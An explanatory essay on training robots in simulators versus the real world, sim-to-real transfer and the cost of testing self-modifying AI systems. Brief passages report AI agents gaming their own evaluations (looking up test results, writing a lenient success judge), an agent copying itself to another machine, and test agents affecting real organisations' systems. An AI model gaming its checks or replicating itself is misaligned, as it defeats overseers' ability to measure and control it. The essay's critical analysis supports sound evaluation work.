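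Restoring the weights can make matters worse if it erases what the learner found out. A robot restored to its policy from before an accident will probably do the same thing again in the same situation. To avoid this, its owner has to keep a separate record of the accident and train the robot on it after restoring the weights. The old policy may also no longer suit a world the accident has changed.

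The separation helps the learner when the robot is lost but the data survive. If a robot sends its experience to a server before it drives into a lake, its replacement can start with everything it learned, including in the last few seconds. Cohen and colleagues mention a similar case, where an agent arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine. On some views of personal identity, the agent would survive the destruction of the original.

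A self-modifying system can also damage its own ability to learn, for instance by breaking its update rule, which is one reason to test a change before relying on it. Something outside the system can undo this damage by reinstalling a working copy, if it has kept one. But reinstalling the copy doesn't undo what the system has already done to other people's machines or money. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had affected the systems of real organisations.

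### Cheap errors and free resets

Most robot errors are far from ruinous, although Hong lists irreversibility among the reasons why practice in the real world is slow. The arm that failed to place a cube lost less than a minute, and the small walking robots could learn by falling. For tasks like these, fear of irreversible mistakes is a poor reason to build a simulator. Engineers can also make a real environment safer, much as parents do for children. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child knows enough to judge unfamiliar dangers.

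A learner trained in a simulator that can always be reset may never learn that some errors are permanent. Suppose a simulated robot earns a reward of 1 point at every step, acts 20 times a second and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its expected future reward is then 100 points, equal to five seconds of undiscounted reward. If a fall simply ends the trial, a 1 per cent risk of falling lowers that total by only 1 point, so the robot will take the risk for any shortcut that gains 2. A real robot that behaved the same way, and that a fall would destroy, would risk losing years of work to save a tenth of a second.

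If each step costs a point instead of earning one, the learner may even prefer to fall early, because a fall ends the penalties.

Engineers can correct this by adding a large penalty for permanent damage. They can also leave the simulated robot wrecked for a while instead of resetting it immediately. *Leave no Trace* did this in its experiments, where a runner that had gone over the cliff stayed at the bottom until it called for a reset. But the engineers have to know which errors are permanent, because the simulator won't distinguish a fall that scratches the paint from one that breaks the robot's neck unless someone programs it to.

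## What simulators get wrong, and how the two are combined

Engineers can program a penalty for a danger they have thought of. But simulators also contain errors, because the designers measured something badly, left out an effect to save computing time, or failed to notice one. A policy trained in the simulator can learn to depend on such an error and then fail on a real robot.

### Contact, delay, cameras and people

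Many simulator errors involve contact. A physics engine usually treats a gripper and a cube as rigid shapes and calculates the forces between them from a few numbers, such as friction. Real fingertips bend, and a small difference in where they press can determine whether the cube stays in the grip. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), As, Tirumala and colleagues trained an arm in simulation to pick up a cube. The real arm found the cube and moved towards it but often failed to grasp and lift it, mainly because of contact that the simulator did not model and differences between the simulated and real camera images.

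Friction is hard to simulate because it changes with speed, dust and wear. The same team trained a remote-controlled race car to park at a given spot. It succeeded in simulation, but the real car often overshot because the simulator modelled drifting tyres inaccurately. According to Hu and colleagues, sponges, poured water and the trace a marker leaves on a board are still extremely hard to simulate accurately.

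A real robot also acts late. On the Atari robot that Javed and colleagues built, the joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after a picture appears on the screen, not counting the time a network needs to choose an action. The game advances about ten frames in that time. A policy trained on an emulator that waits for each action has not had to allow for this delay. But delay is one of the easier errors to correct, because an engineer can measure it and add it to the simulator.

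Simulated camera images introduce a different kind of error. A rendered table may have the right shape but the wrong reflections, and a network can learn to rely on a detail that exists only in the rendering.

People are probably the hardest part of the world to simulate, which is why Cursor trains its coding model partly on real users. People also adapt to a robot's behaviour. Someone who has seen a robot hesitate at doorways may start holding the door open, and recordings made before the robot arrived wouldn't include that.

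### Why walking transfers better than grasping

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why simulation became the standard way to train robots to walk but not to handle objects. A walking robot's only contact is usually between its feet and the floor, while handling involves many contacts that are harder to model. Handling also needs a large supply of simulated objects and rooms, which take a lot of engineering to produce, whereas a walking policy can often work without a camera, from a short list of numbers.

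A walking robot can also adjust to hidden conditions as it moves. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a two-stage method. A teacher policy first trains in simulation with information a real robot lacks, including the exact friction, the terrain and any outside pushes. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the recent history of its joint angles and motion sensor readings. If a foot slides further than usual, that history contains evidence of a slippery floor, so the student can change its gait without changing its weights. In a version called RMA, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the hidden conditions instead of copying its actions.

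This works partly because walking gives the robot many chances to correct small errors. If a foot slips a little, the robot can adjust on the next step half a second later, but once a cup slips out of a gripper, the robot has already dropped it.

After ordinary training in simulation, the walking policy that As and colleagues used transferred well to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. They needed a weaker policy to study how to repair one, so they limited the forward speeds practised in simulation to a third of the usual range. The resulting policy was less stable on the real robot.

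### Varying the simulator and measuring the robot

If engineers don't know a quantity exactly, they can vary it from one simulated trial to the next. This is domain randomisation, which applies Jakobi's idea from the 1990s on a much larger scale. Let $e$ stand for everything that varies, such as friction, lighting and the weight of the robot's parts, and let $p$ be the distribution from which the software draws it. The learner then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

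$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim p}\left[J_e(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_e$ is the average total reward in a simulator with settings $e$. A policy that works only at one exact friction value scores badly on this average.

The learner needs to see a lot of variation. In one study, As and colleagues trained one policy for the Go1 robot with 128 randomised copies and another with 8,192. The two policies reached similar scores in simulation, but on the real robot the one trained with 128 copies was less stable and earned significantly less reward.

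Randomisation can make a policy too cautious, since one that has to work on both ice and carpet may walk on carpet as carefully as on ice. It also can't correct for something the simulator leaves out. For example, varying a rigid cube's weight and friction won't make it deform like a sponge.

The alternative is to measure the real system and fit the simulator to it, which engineers call system identification. The course notes in Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* give its simplest form:

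$$e^{*}=\arg\min_{e}\sum_t\left|x^{\text{real}}_{t+1}-f_{\text{sim}}\!\left(x^{\text{real}}_t,u_t,e\right)\right|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the motor command, and $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The fitted settings $e^*$ bring the predictions as close as possible to what really happened. If a cube moving at 1 metre per second slides 17 centimetres before it stops, the engineer sets the friction coefficient to about 0.3, which reproduces that distance. The choice of test affects which settings can be estimated. Sliding the cube gives a good estimate of its friction but not its weight, because under simple friction a heavy cube and a light one stop at the same distance.

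Fitting adjusts only the numbers the simulator already has, so if it has one friction value for the whole table and one end is sticky, that value will be wrong somewhere. A residual model is more flexible. It is a network trained to predict the simulator's error so that the software can correct it. It can represent effects that no engineer described, but it needs real measurements of them. Both kinds of correction go out of date as the robot wears.

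Some companies now try to rebuild whole scenes this way. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) presents a system that records a real task and reconstructs the robot, objects and surroundings as an interactive simulation. In its box-packing example, the same sequence of actions produced closely matching movements and outcomes in the simulation and in reality. World Labs, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says that a traditional simulator alone is not enough to match reality consistently.

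### A humanoid that learned to fetch bowls

Rayyan and colleagues relied on randomisation and used no real-world training. Their humanoid, a Unitree G1, had to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, guided by cameras on its head and wrist.

They began with simulated demonstrations. In each of about 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes, a scripted controller fetched the bowl using information the real robot would not have, such as the bowl's exact position. This produced roughly 650 hours of experience in about 40 hours on one graphics processor. The software varied the textures, lighting, cameras, table height and bowl position, and added small errors to the robot's commands. The listed variations do not include friction or weight.

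A network then learned to copy the controller. Its success rate in simulation rose from 40 per cent with 5,000 demonstrations to 67 per cent with 50,000, but tripling that number made no further difference. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this to the controller's use of fixed stages (reach, descend, close, lift). The controller kept an internal record of the current stage, which the network did not receive. The network had to infer from the images when to stop walking and start grasping, and it often reached for the bowl from too far away.

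Reinforcement learning corrected much of this. The simulator ran eight attempts from exactly the same starting state, and the algorithm compared each attempt with the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the actions in the successful attempts become more probable. The algorithm discards any group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because the network can't learn anything from it. The comparison depends on perfect resets, which only a simulator can provide.

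This training raised the success rate in simulation to 83 per cent. It made almost no difference to a network that had copied only 5,000 demonstrations, because too many of that network's groups failed completely.

The final policy fetched the bowl in 22 of 30 trials (73.3 per cent) on the real robot, in rooms it had never seen. The policy that had only copied demonstrations succeeded in 17 of 30. The five extra successes could be chance, though the improvement is about as large as the one in simulation. Thirty trials are also too few to show that the fall from 83 to 73.3 per cent is real.

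Transfer was much more fragile than that small drop suggests. The network processed images with DINOv3, a network that others had already trained. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with a similar network, SigLIP, the copying policy still succeeded 42 per cent of the time in simulation but failed all ten trials on the robot. A version of the policy that gave joint positions as absolute targets, instead of changes from the current pose, succeeded 45 per cent of the time in simulation but never on the robot.

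The policy handles only bowls. A version for many kinds of object reached 62 per cent in simulation. It was noticeably less reliable on the real robot, though Rayyan and colleagues tested it there only informally. A separate, fixed controller manages walking and balance, so the robot can't learn to brace itself against a heavy object.

### The same robot, built twice

Hong's second premise is that whatever a system learns in reality transfers perfectly. Javed and colleagues tested a very similar claim with their Atari robot.

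They first had to make the robot last. Besides the worn plastic gears, screws came loose and a plastic part connecting a motor to the mechanism broke. The joystick also wore out, which surprised them because people use the same model for years. The robot's jerky movements were the cause. Smoother settings solved that problem but occasionally let the current rise so high that someone had to restart a motor. They therefore added a reflex that briefly releases a motor when its current passes a limit. After these repairs, the robot learned six games in runs of five and a half hours, with four or five runs per game. The experiments took about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene.

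In a separate test, the robot practised each game for six hours. Javed and colleagues then moved the six policies to a second robot of the same design with its own joystick, and all six scored lower. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Javed and colleagues let learning continue on the second robot in two of the games, and performance improved in both.

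The premise of perfect transfer is therefore false even for two robots built from the same plans. At best, what a robot learns transfers perfectly only to the same robot in the same condition, and that condition changes as the robot wears.

A policy trained on one real robot has the same weakness as one trained in a simulator without randomisation, because it never has to cope with a slightly different body. A simulator can give each simulated robot a different body. A policy from a well-randomised simulator might even do better on a new robot than one trained on another real robot, although Javed and colleagues did not compare the two and expect simulation to introduce larger differences. A fleet of real robots provides similar variety, and the phone-packing policy trained on 96 robots worked well on two robots that had supplied none of its data.

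### How practice can destroy a good policy

An obvious way to combine the two environments is to train a policy in simulation and then continue training it on the robot. When As and colleagues tried this in more than 100 real training runs with the arm, the Go1 and the race car, they found that Soft Actor-Critic can destroy the policy learned in simulation.

The trouble starts with the critic, which learned to predict rewards in the simulator and gets some of them wrong on the real robot. For instance, it may overrate driving fast towards the parking spot, because the simulated tyres would have stopped the car in time. The policy then shifts towards the overrated action. This takes the car into states that were rare in training, where the critic's predictions are even less reliable, and the next update makes the policy worse again, in what As and colleagues call a downward spiral.

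Their analysis compares two speeds of learning. After each change in the policy or the data, the critic needs several updates to catch up. If the policy changes before it has done so, the change rests on outdated predictions. The resulting error in the policy's weights is at most

$$\beta\,C\,q^{M}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the critic is from where it would settle, $q$ is the share of that error left after one critic update, and $M$ is the number of critic updates before each policy update. The learning rate $\beta$ affects the size of each policy update, and $C$ measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the policy. If $q$ is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90 per cent of the error and 20 updates leave 12 per cent. The formula is an approximation that assumes the critic is already close to settling, so it is more useful for explaining the spiral than for predicting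 when one will start.

The remedy has three main parts, the simplest of which is to update the policy more slowly. As et al. updated the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001. When they updated the policy and critic equally often at the same learning rate, none of the three robots improved.

They also used a warm start, in which the robot runs the policy trained in simulation for a while and stores the results before the algorithm updates the policy or the critic. This took 20 trials on the arm and five on each of the other robots. It made learning clearly more stable on the Go1 and the car, but the arm learned well without it. The warm start did not help enough if the policy then changed too quickly.

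The third part is to keep old data. At first, half of each training sample comes from earlier experience, and that share gradually falls to zero so that the final policy learns only from new real steps. The old data keep the critic from changing too suddenly. To test this, As and colleagues ran four experiments in a row on each robot, with each run using the data from the earlier ones, and learning improved as the data accumulated. Data kept from the simulator also made learning more stable, even without a warm start.

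With these changes, the arm went from often dropping the cube to almost always succeeding. This took about ten minutes, including the time for resets and for sending data over the internet. The car parked faster and more accurately after 20 trials. Both robots needed very little real practice, but each experiment used only three random seeds, and people still had to reset the robots and keep them safe.

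The choice of algorithm does not explain the original drop in performance. Policies trained with PPO also did much worse on all three real robots than Soft Actor-Critic policies did after training on those robots.

### Simulators learned from video

Engineers can train a world model on recorded data instead of describing the physics themselves, as in *DayDreamer*. Newer systems often start with a large video-generating network and train it further to predict what a robot's camera will record after a given sequence of actions. In principle, such a model can learn how cloth or water behaves, which physics engines handle badly. But it is reliable only in situations that resemble its training data, and it can produce a convincing video of a grasp succeeding when the real grasp would fail.

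*WorldSample* uses a world model to get more from each real attempt. The software takes a recorded attempt and changes the actions slightly, scaling them up or down by as much as 20 per cent and adding a little noise. The world model generates a video of what would have happened, and another network estimates whether the altered attempt would have succeeded. This happens in the background while the robot keeps practising.

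A model trained only on human demonstrations predicted video poorly, because people perform a task in a narrow range of ways. Adding the robot's own attempts, including its mistakes, to the training data improved the match with real video by 19.4 decibels, which means that the average squared error per pixel fell by a factor of nearly 90. A world model can therefore reduce the amount of real practice a robot needs, but training the model first requires some real practice, including failures.

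The invented attempts can also do harm. *WorldSample* limits them to at most 30 per cent of the training data and uses fewer while the policy is still uncertain. When the researchers removed this schedule on a task of inserting a block into a hole, the success rate fell from 95 to 61 per cent, slightly below the 63 per cent of HIL-SERL, which learned with no invented data. When they instead removed the second safeguard, which balances invented successes against invented failures, the rate fell to 76 per cent. Removing both safeguards left it at 86 per cent, though training took more than twice as long. The paper does not explain why removing both did less harm than removing either one, so chance may have had a large effect on the individual figures.

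*WorldSample* reports in its summary a 28 per cent improvement in success and 59 per cent fewer training steps than its rivals. The first figure doesn't quite match its results. Across five tasks, average success rose from 56 per cent with HIL-SERL to 82 per cent, a gain of 26 percentage points, or about 46 per cent in relative terms. The second figure is correct, since average training steps fell from 56,000 to 23,000. But training time fell by only about 23 per cent, from 83 to 64 minutes. The robot practises throughout that time, so 23 per cent is the better estimate of how much real practice the world model saved.

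The comparison also included WMPO, which improves its policy almost entirely inside the world model. It succeeded 69 per cent of the time on average, and training took more than nine hours. Generating video is slow, so this kind of simulator has little of the speed advantage of a physics engine.

### What the simulator contributes

Hu and colleagues' SLAC uses a conventional simulator to produce a set of safe movements. The robot then learns the task in the real world by combining those movements.

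The movements work like a panel of switches. Each switch should control one thing, such as where the robot's base stands or whether its hand touches the table, and affect everything else as little as possible. In simulation, the learner therefore maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[I(S^i;Z^i)-\lambda\,I(S^{\neg i};Z^i)\right]$$

where $Z^i$ is the setting of switch $i$, $S^i$ is the thing it should control and $S^{\neg i}$ is everything else. The function $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Hu and colleagues recommend a small $\lambda$, such as 0.1, because some side effects are unavoidable, for example when the robot has to move one object with another. The simulator also subtracts reward for collisions, sudden movements and excessive force.

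The real robot then learns from its camera which settings to choose. If a movement differs slightly from the simulation, the robot sees the real result and can pick another setting. The simulator can therefore be crude. Each simulator took less than 20 minutes to build using ready-made objects.

After 50 minutes of real practice per task, SLAC succeeded in seven to nine of ten trials on four tasks. A policy trained only in simulation succeeded in zero to four, and one that learned only on the real robot never succeeded. SLAC broke the safety limits five times during all its real training, compared with 45 times for learning from scratch and 130 times for fine-tuning with data from a full simulation of the task.

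*SimLauncher* takes the opposite approach and copies the real scene as closely as possible. Its engineers ran the same actions in the simulator and on the robot, compared the movements and adjusted the simulator to match. A policy trained in this replica then produced hundreds of simulated demonstrations and 20 successful real ones. While a new policy learned on the real robot, the simulator-trained policy also generated actions, and the software favoured whichever policy's action the critic rated higher.

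| System | What the simulator supplies | Real practice per task | Success | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Safe movements | 50 minutes | 7–9 of 10 | 0–4 of 10 with no more practice |
| *SimLauncher* | Demonstrations and suggested actions | 20–42 minutes | 100% | 20–82% after the same time |
| *WorldSample* | Altered versions of real attempts | 64 minutes on average | 82% | 56% after 83 minutes |

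Only *WorldSample* gives a figure for the real practice saved. The other two compare success after similar amounts of practice, which doesn't show how much longer the rival methods would have needed to reach the same success, or whether they would have reached it at all.

*SimLauncher* allows a rough comparison of simulated and human demonstrations. A policy that copied 20 human demonstrations of moving a banana onto a scale succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Fifty simulated demonstrations gave 55 per cent success and 100 gave 70 per cent, so it took perhaps four simulated demonstrations to match one human one. Going from 100 to 1,000 simulated demonstrations added only 5 percentage points. Real-world practice then raised success to 100 per cent in about 38 minutes.

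### Where robots should practise

Researchers disagree about whether robots should learn mostly in simulation or in the real world. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder expects robots to develop as language models did, which first imitated large amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning. He argues that imitation alone led language models to give confident wrong answers, because a plausible guess usually resembles the right answer more closely than an admission of doubt does. Reinforcement learning made them more reliable by rewarding correct answers. Robots that imitate people are also unreliable, and Vedder thinks it is unrealistic for people to keep correcting them on every new task. He has "a high degree of confidence" that the solution is reinforcement learning in traditional simulators built from real scenes.

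The results with the bowl-fetching humanoid fit this view well. Imitation stopped improving the policy, reinforcement learning in simulation improved it further, and the gain seemed to carry over to the real robot. The comparison with language models is weaker in another respect, because a simulated bowl only approximates a real one, while a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem is the real test and has no reality gap.

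Sergey Levine thinks real robot data is indispensable and that simulation, human video and recordings from handheld grippers can only supplement it. He expects these substitutes to work less well as models improve, because a more capable model can more easily distinguish them from real robot data and learn separate behaviour for each. In *From Generalists to Specialists*, Zhang and Anwar also favour practice on real robots and find that the substitutes rarely provide detailed enough information.

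*SimLauncher* offers some evidence for Levine's worry. When the researchers removed the 20 real demonstrations and kept the simulated ones, performance fell more than in any of their other tests. The critic gave real experience lower ratings, possibly because it had learned to associate success with features of the simulation. But with a simpler learning method, 100 simulated demonstrations helped a real robot more than 20 human ones did.

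Levine's case is strongest for tasks that involve materials no simulator handles well, and Vedder's for tasks with rigid objects and many different rooms. A single task can have parts of both kinds. Hu and colleagues trained a robot to wipe a whiteboard, using a simulator that contained a board to touch and obstacles to avoid but no ink. The robot learned to remove the marks on the real board.

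## Systems that modify themselves

A robot that rewrites its own code or its way of learning needs trials to find out whether each change helped, in addition to the trials it needs to learn a task. Hong argues that leaving the simulator makes learning slow again, but does not count these extra trials, which can outnumber the ones the task requires.

Ordinary weight updates mostly don't have to be tested one by one, because the learning algorithm calculates from the data which way to move each weight. There is no such calculation for a rewritten reward or update rule, so the system has to try the change to see whether it helps.

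### Telling 91 per cent from 90

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 90 per cent of the time, changes its code, and now has a true success rate of 91 per cent. It knows neither rate and can only estimate them by running both versions. To tell rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. The two $z$ values set how often the test may be wrong. By convention, two equally good versions should look different only 5 per cent of the time (the significance level), and the test should detect a real difference 80 per cent of the time (its power). That makes the values 1.96 and 0.84.

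Each version needs about 13,500 trials, which takes more than nine days at one trial a minute. If the change had raised the success rate from 80 to 90 per cent, about 200 trials per version would have been enough, or a little over three hours. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of trials, because the formula divides by the square of the gain.

Confirming the one-point gain would cost about $5,100 at the 19 cents per trial calculated earlier for a robot with its own attendant. The trials are independent, so a fleet of 96 robots could divide them evenly and finish both versions in under five hours. But a system that builds each change on the last has to wait for each result before testing the next change. A hundred such tests in a row would take the fleet almost three weeks, or half that if it reused the old version's results each time. Reusing them assumes that the robots have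 not worn and their surroundings have not changed.

A simulator with a speed-up factor of 10,000 could run 13,500 ten-second trials in under 14 seconds. It can also start both versions from the same state with the same random disturbances. If the new version does better in 2 per cent of these matched trials, the old one does better in 1 per cent, and they get the same result in the rest, about 2,350 trials are enough. Testing is therefore one of the best uses of a simulator, as long as gains in simulation carry over to reality. They may not. Two versions of the bowl-fetching humanoid's policy often succeeded in simulation but never on the real robot.

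A system on a real robot can save trials by testing several changes together. If five changes each add one percentage point, raising the success rate from 85 to 90 per cent, testing them together needs about 680 trials per version. Testing them separately would need between 14,700 and 19,500 trials per version for each change. However, the combined test doesn't show which changes helped, so a harmful one could go unnoticed.

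If the system runs only 200 trials and keeps whichever version scores higher, it would accept a change that lowers the success rate from 91 to 90 per cent about a third of the time. Even with the full test, two or three out of a hundred changes that do nothing will pass as improvements, so a system that tries enough changes will accept some by mistake.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, describes simulated experiments by Wei and colleagues in which an AI agent repeatedly revised the software around a robot's policy. Performance fell within a few rounds when the agent accepted every revision. When each revision had to beat the current version to be accepted, success on held-out tasks rose from 51 to 67 per cent, using 100 trials per round.

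A test can also be too strict. In a synthetic pushing task, Ma and Wu applied two tests to the same stream of updates. The more conservative test accepted none, and the other accepted 31.6 per cent with 2,000 trials per stage. In separate runs, a learner that accepted every update learned better than one using either test. The updates came from training on stored experience, so they were probably good more often than an agent's rewrites of its own software would be.

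### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate matters, and then the number of trials becomes enormous. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, asks how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The human rate in the United States was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If $r$ is that rate per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-rn}$. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance has to fall to 5 per cent, so

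$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years without a single death. With one death, they would need to drive about 435 million miles by the same calculation.

These miles are evidence about the software that drove them. On a strict reading, every software change restarts the count, and a fleet that received new software each month would cover less than 1 per cent of the distance before starting again. Restarting the count is too strict for a corrected street name, since engineers can trace which parts of a program use the name. It is much more reasonable for a retrained neural network, because changing the weights can alter the car's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the change.

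Engineers can count more common events, such as near misses, or replay recorded situations with the new software. With either method, they need evidence that the results predict deaths. Luo and colleagues recommend in their survey that a self-revising robot keep a record of which safety checks people ran on which version of each component, and mark a check as out of date when something it depends on changes. For example, a force limit tested with one controller may no longer be safe after the robot learns to move faster.

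A system that modifies itself every hour could therefore become very good at its task long before anyone could show that it was safe. A simulator would shorten the time needed to show safety only if it produced rare accidents at the right rate, and checking that rate requires real-world driving.

### Judging changes within one life

A robot that is never reset can't run its old and new versions from the same starting point. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, proposed a way for such a learner to judge its own changes as it goes along.

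Some of the learner's actions alter its own policy. For each alteration it records the time and what it would need to undo it. At certain checkpoints it compares how fast it has earned reward since each change. If $t$ is the present time, $R(t)$ the total reward so far and $v_1 < v_2 < \dots$ the times of the changes still in force, the learner requires that

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_2)}{t-v_2} < \dots$$

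The learner's average reward since each change must be higher than its average reward since the previous change. If this condition fails, the learner undoes its changes one at a time, starting with the newest, until the condition holds.

For example, suppose a learner earns 1 point an hour for 100 hours and makes change A. It then earns 1.2 points an hour for 100 hours and makes change B, after which it earns 1.1. At hour 300 it has 330 points. Its average is 1.1 points an hour over its whole life, 1.15 since A and 1.1 since B. The learner undoes B because the average since B is lower than the average since A. It keeps A because the average since A is higher than the lifetime average.

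The time the learner spends thinking about its changes also counts, so endless self-examination lowers its score. A change gets credit for everything that happens afterwards, which rewards changes that make later learning faster but can also reward luck. If someone had given the robot easier cubes at hour 200, B would have looked like a great success. The comparison has no control group and doesn't account for chance, so the difference between 1.15 and 1.1 might be noise. Undoing a change restores the policy but doesn't repair anything the robot broke while using it.

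### A coding agent that edits itself

Schmidhuber later described a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with tests, because in practice most changes can't be proven beneficial.

The system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The first agent has only two tools, for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent examines records of its own performance on a set of programming problems, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent and stores it if it can still edit code. It keeps weaker agents too, because their features may be useful later. It is more likely to pick agents that score well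 and have few descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

After 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes the agents made to themselves included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs. Success rates on both benchmarks were lower when the original agent made all the changes or when the system kept no archive.

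Choosing the best of many agents exaggerates progress somewhat. If 80 agents, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, took a 200-task test, the best would score nearly 59 per cent by luck. This effect is too small to explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent, and about 36 tasks per version would be enough to detect a gain that large. The individual steps were presumably much smaller and so harder to detect. Full tests were so expensive that Zhang and colleagues gave each new agent just 10 tasks at first and gave more only to promising agents.

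The agents rewrote only part of the system. The language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive never changed. Every test was software, so the system could run each agent in a sandbox, throw it away and start another. Hong's premises about a slow and irreversible reality therefore don't apply here. Linking the tests to self-improvement assumes that an agent that is better at programming problems is also better at reprogramming itself. That is plausible for a coding agent, but a robot that gets better at folding shirts doesn't get better at rewriting its own learning algorithm as a result.

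A system can also raise its test score without improving much at anything else. In RLE-Bench, described in the survey by Luo and colleagues, coding agents improved simulated robots on tests whose results the agents could look up. The robots' scores fell by 19 to 41 points out of 100 on hidden variations of the tasks. In SEAR, another simulated experiment, an agent wrote and then used its own program for judging success. Of the 699 later attempts the program counted as successes, 91 per cent were failures. That run ended with a true success rate of 4.6 per cent, against 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two runs without the faulty program. A self-modifying system therefore needs at least one test that it can't rewrite, and on a robot that test usually requires real trials.

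### A robot that chooses what to practise

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system that lets a robot arm improve through real trials on a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug rack. FIND almost never resets the table between trials. It uses a language model that can interpret images to identify which of eight tasks are possible in the scene the last trial left behind. If the mug is on the rack, for example, the robot can practise taking it off.

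Among the possible tasks, FIND prefers those at which the robot has recently failed. If $\hat p_i$ is the success rate in the last 20 trials of task $i$, the chance of choosing it is

$$P_i = \frac{\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_i)}{\sum_j \max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_j)}$$

where the sum covers the possible tasks and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum that keeps every task in use. If the robot can open the drawer 90 per cent of the time and hang the mug 40 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises with the mug six times out of seven. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate, but here a rough estimate is good enough. If it is wrong, the robot merely spends a few trials on a less useful task, whereas a wrong verdict on a change to its code could spoil everything that follows.

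After each attempt, the language model compares pictures from before and after to determine whether the robot succeeded. The robot's main policy is a pretrained vision-language-action model whose weights stay fixed. A small second network learns corrections to the main policy's actions, and the robot uses a correction only when the critic predicts that it will help.

Success across the eight tasks rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent, averaged over five training runs. People judged these results separately from the language model, using 20 trials per task in each run. Each measurement of a run's progress therefore took 160 trials, about a third of the 456 that a robot completed in a typical six hours of practice. During those six hours a person had to step in 30 times, mostly because an object had fallen into an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

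FIND answers part of Hong's argument. The robot needed no simulator of its tasks, few resets and no human labels during practice, and it improved noticeably within a practical number of trials. But it started with a pretrained model and 50 demonstrations of each task, so the result doesn't show how a learner would do starting from nothing. Fang and colleagues also chose tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, and the method would be of little use for practising a task that can't be undone, such as cracking an egg. The robot changed only its corrections, while people had fixed the list of tasks, the judge and the learning algorithm.

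### When the improver improves

Repeated improvement of this kind isn't yet recursive. Luo and colleagues explain the difference with a robot that keeps missing a grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to its training data makes the robot better at grasping, while changing the rule that selects which failures to correct makes it better at learning. The improver is the person or program that devises such rules. Self-improvement becomes recursive only when the improver gets better by learning from earlier repairs, then uses that ability to improve itself again.

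To test this, researchers would give the old and new improvers the same new failures and have each write a training procedure. They would train identical robots with the two procedures and compare the results. Next, the new improver would revise itself twice, once with its notes on earlier repairs and once without them. The revision made with the notes should train robots better than both the revision made without them and the unrevised improver.

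The survey estimates that training four robots would take about 1,200 trials, at 300 practice trials each. Telling 80 from 90 per cent would take another 200 test trials per robot, bringing the total to 2,000, or 33 hours at one trial a minute. That covers a single run with one kind of failure, and a convincing result would need several runs.

Luo and colleagues found no physical study that isolates a recursive gain. Some recent systems have some of the required components. PhysEvo, for instance, can revise the tools it uses to diagnose its own failures, and a real robot arm succeeded in 84 per cent of 25 trials while the revisions were under way. But nobody has tested whether its earlier repairs made it better at making new ones. The closest results come from simulation and lack the necessary controls.

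An improver also learns from far fewer examples than the robot it improves, because it gets only one result for each change it tries, while the robot learns something from every step. If training a robot takes 300 trials and testing it takes 200, then 80 changes, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine made, would keep one robot running nonstop for 28 days. This is the strongest support for Hong's conclusion in the case he cares about, but it holds only if the improver tests every change on real robots. An improver that used a simulator to reject its worst ideas would need real trials only for the rest.

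### Whether slow trials limit AI progress

Hong's argument is part of a larger dispute about how fast AI systems could improve if they did AI research themselves. Both sides mostly accept that physical trials are slow, but disagree about how many such trials AI systems would need and whether simulators could replace them.

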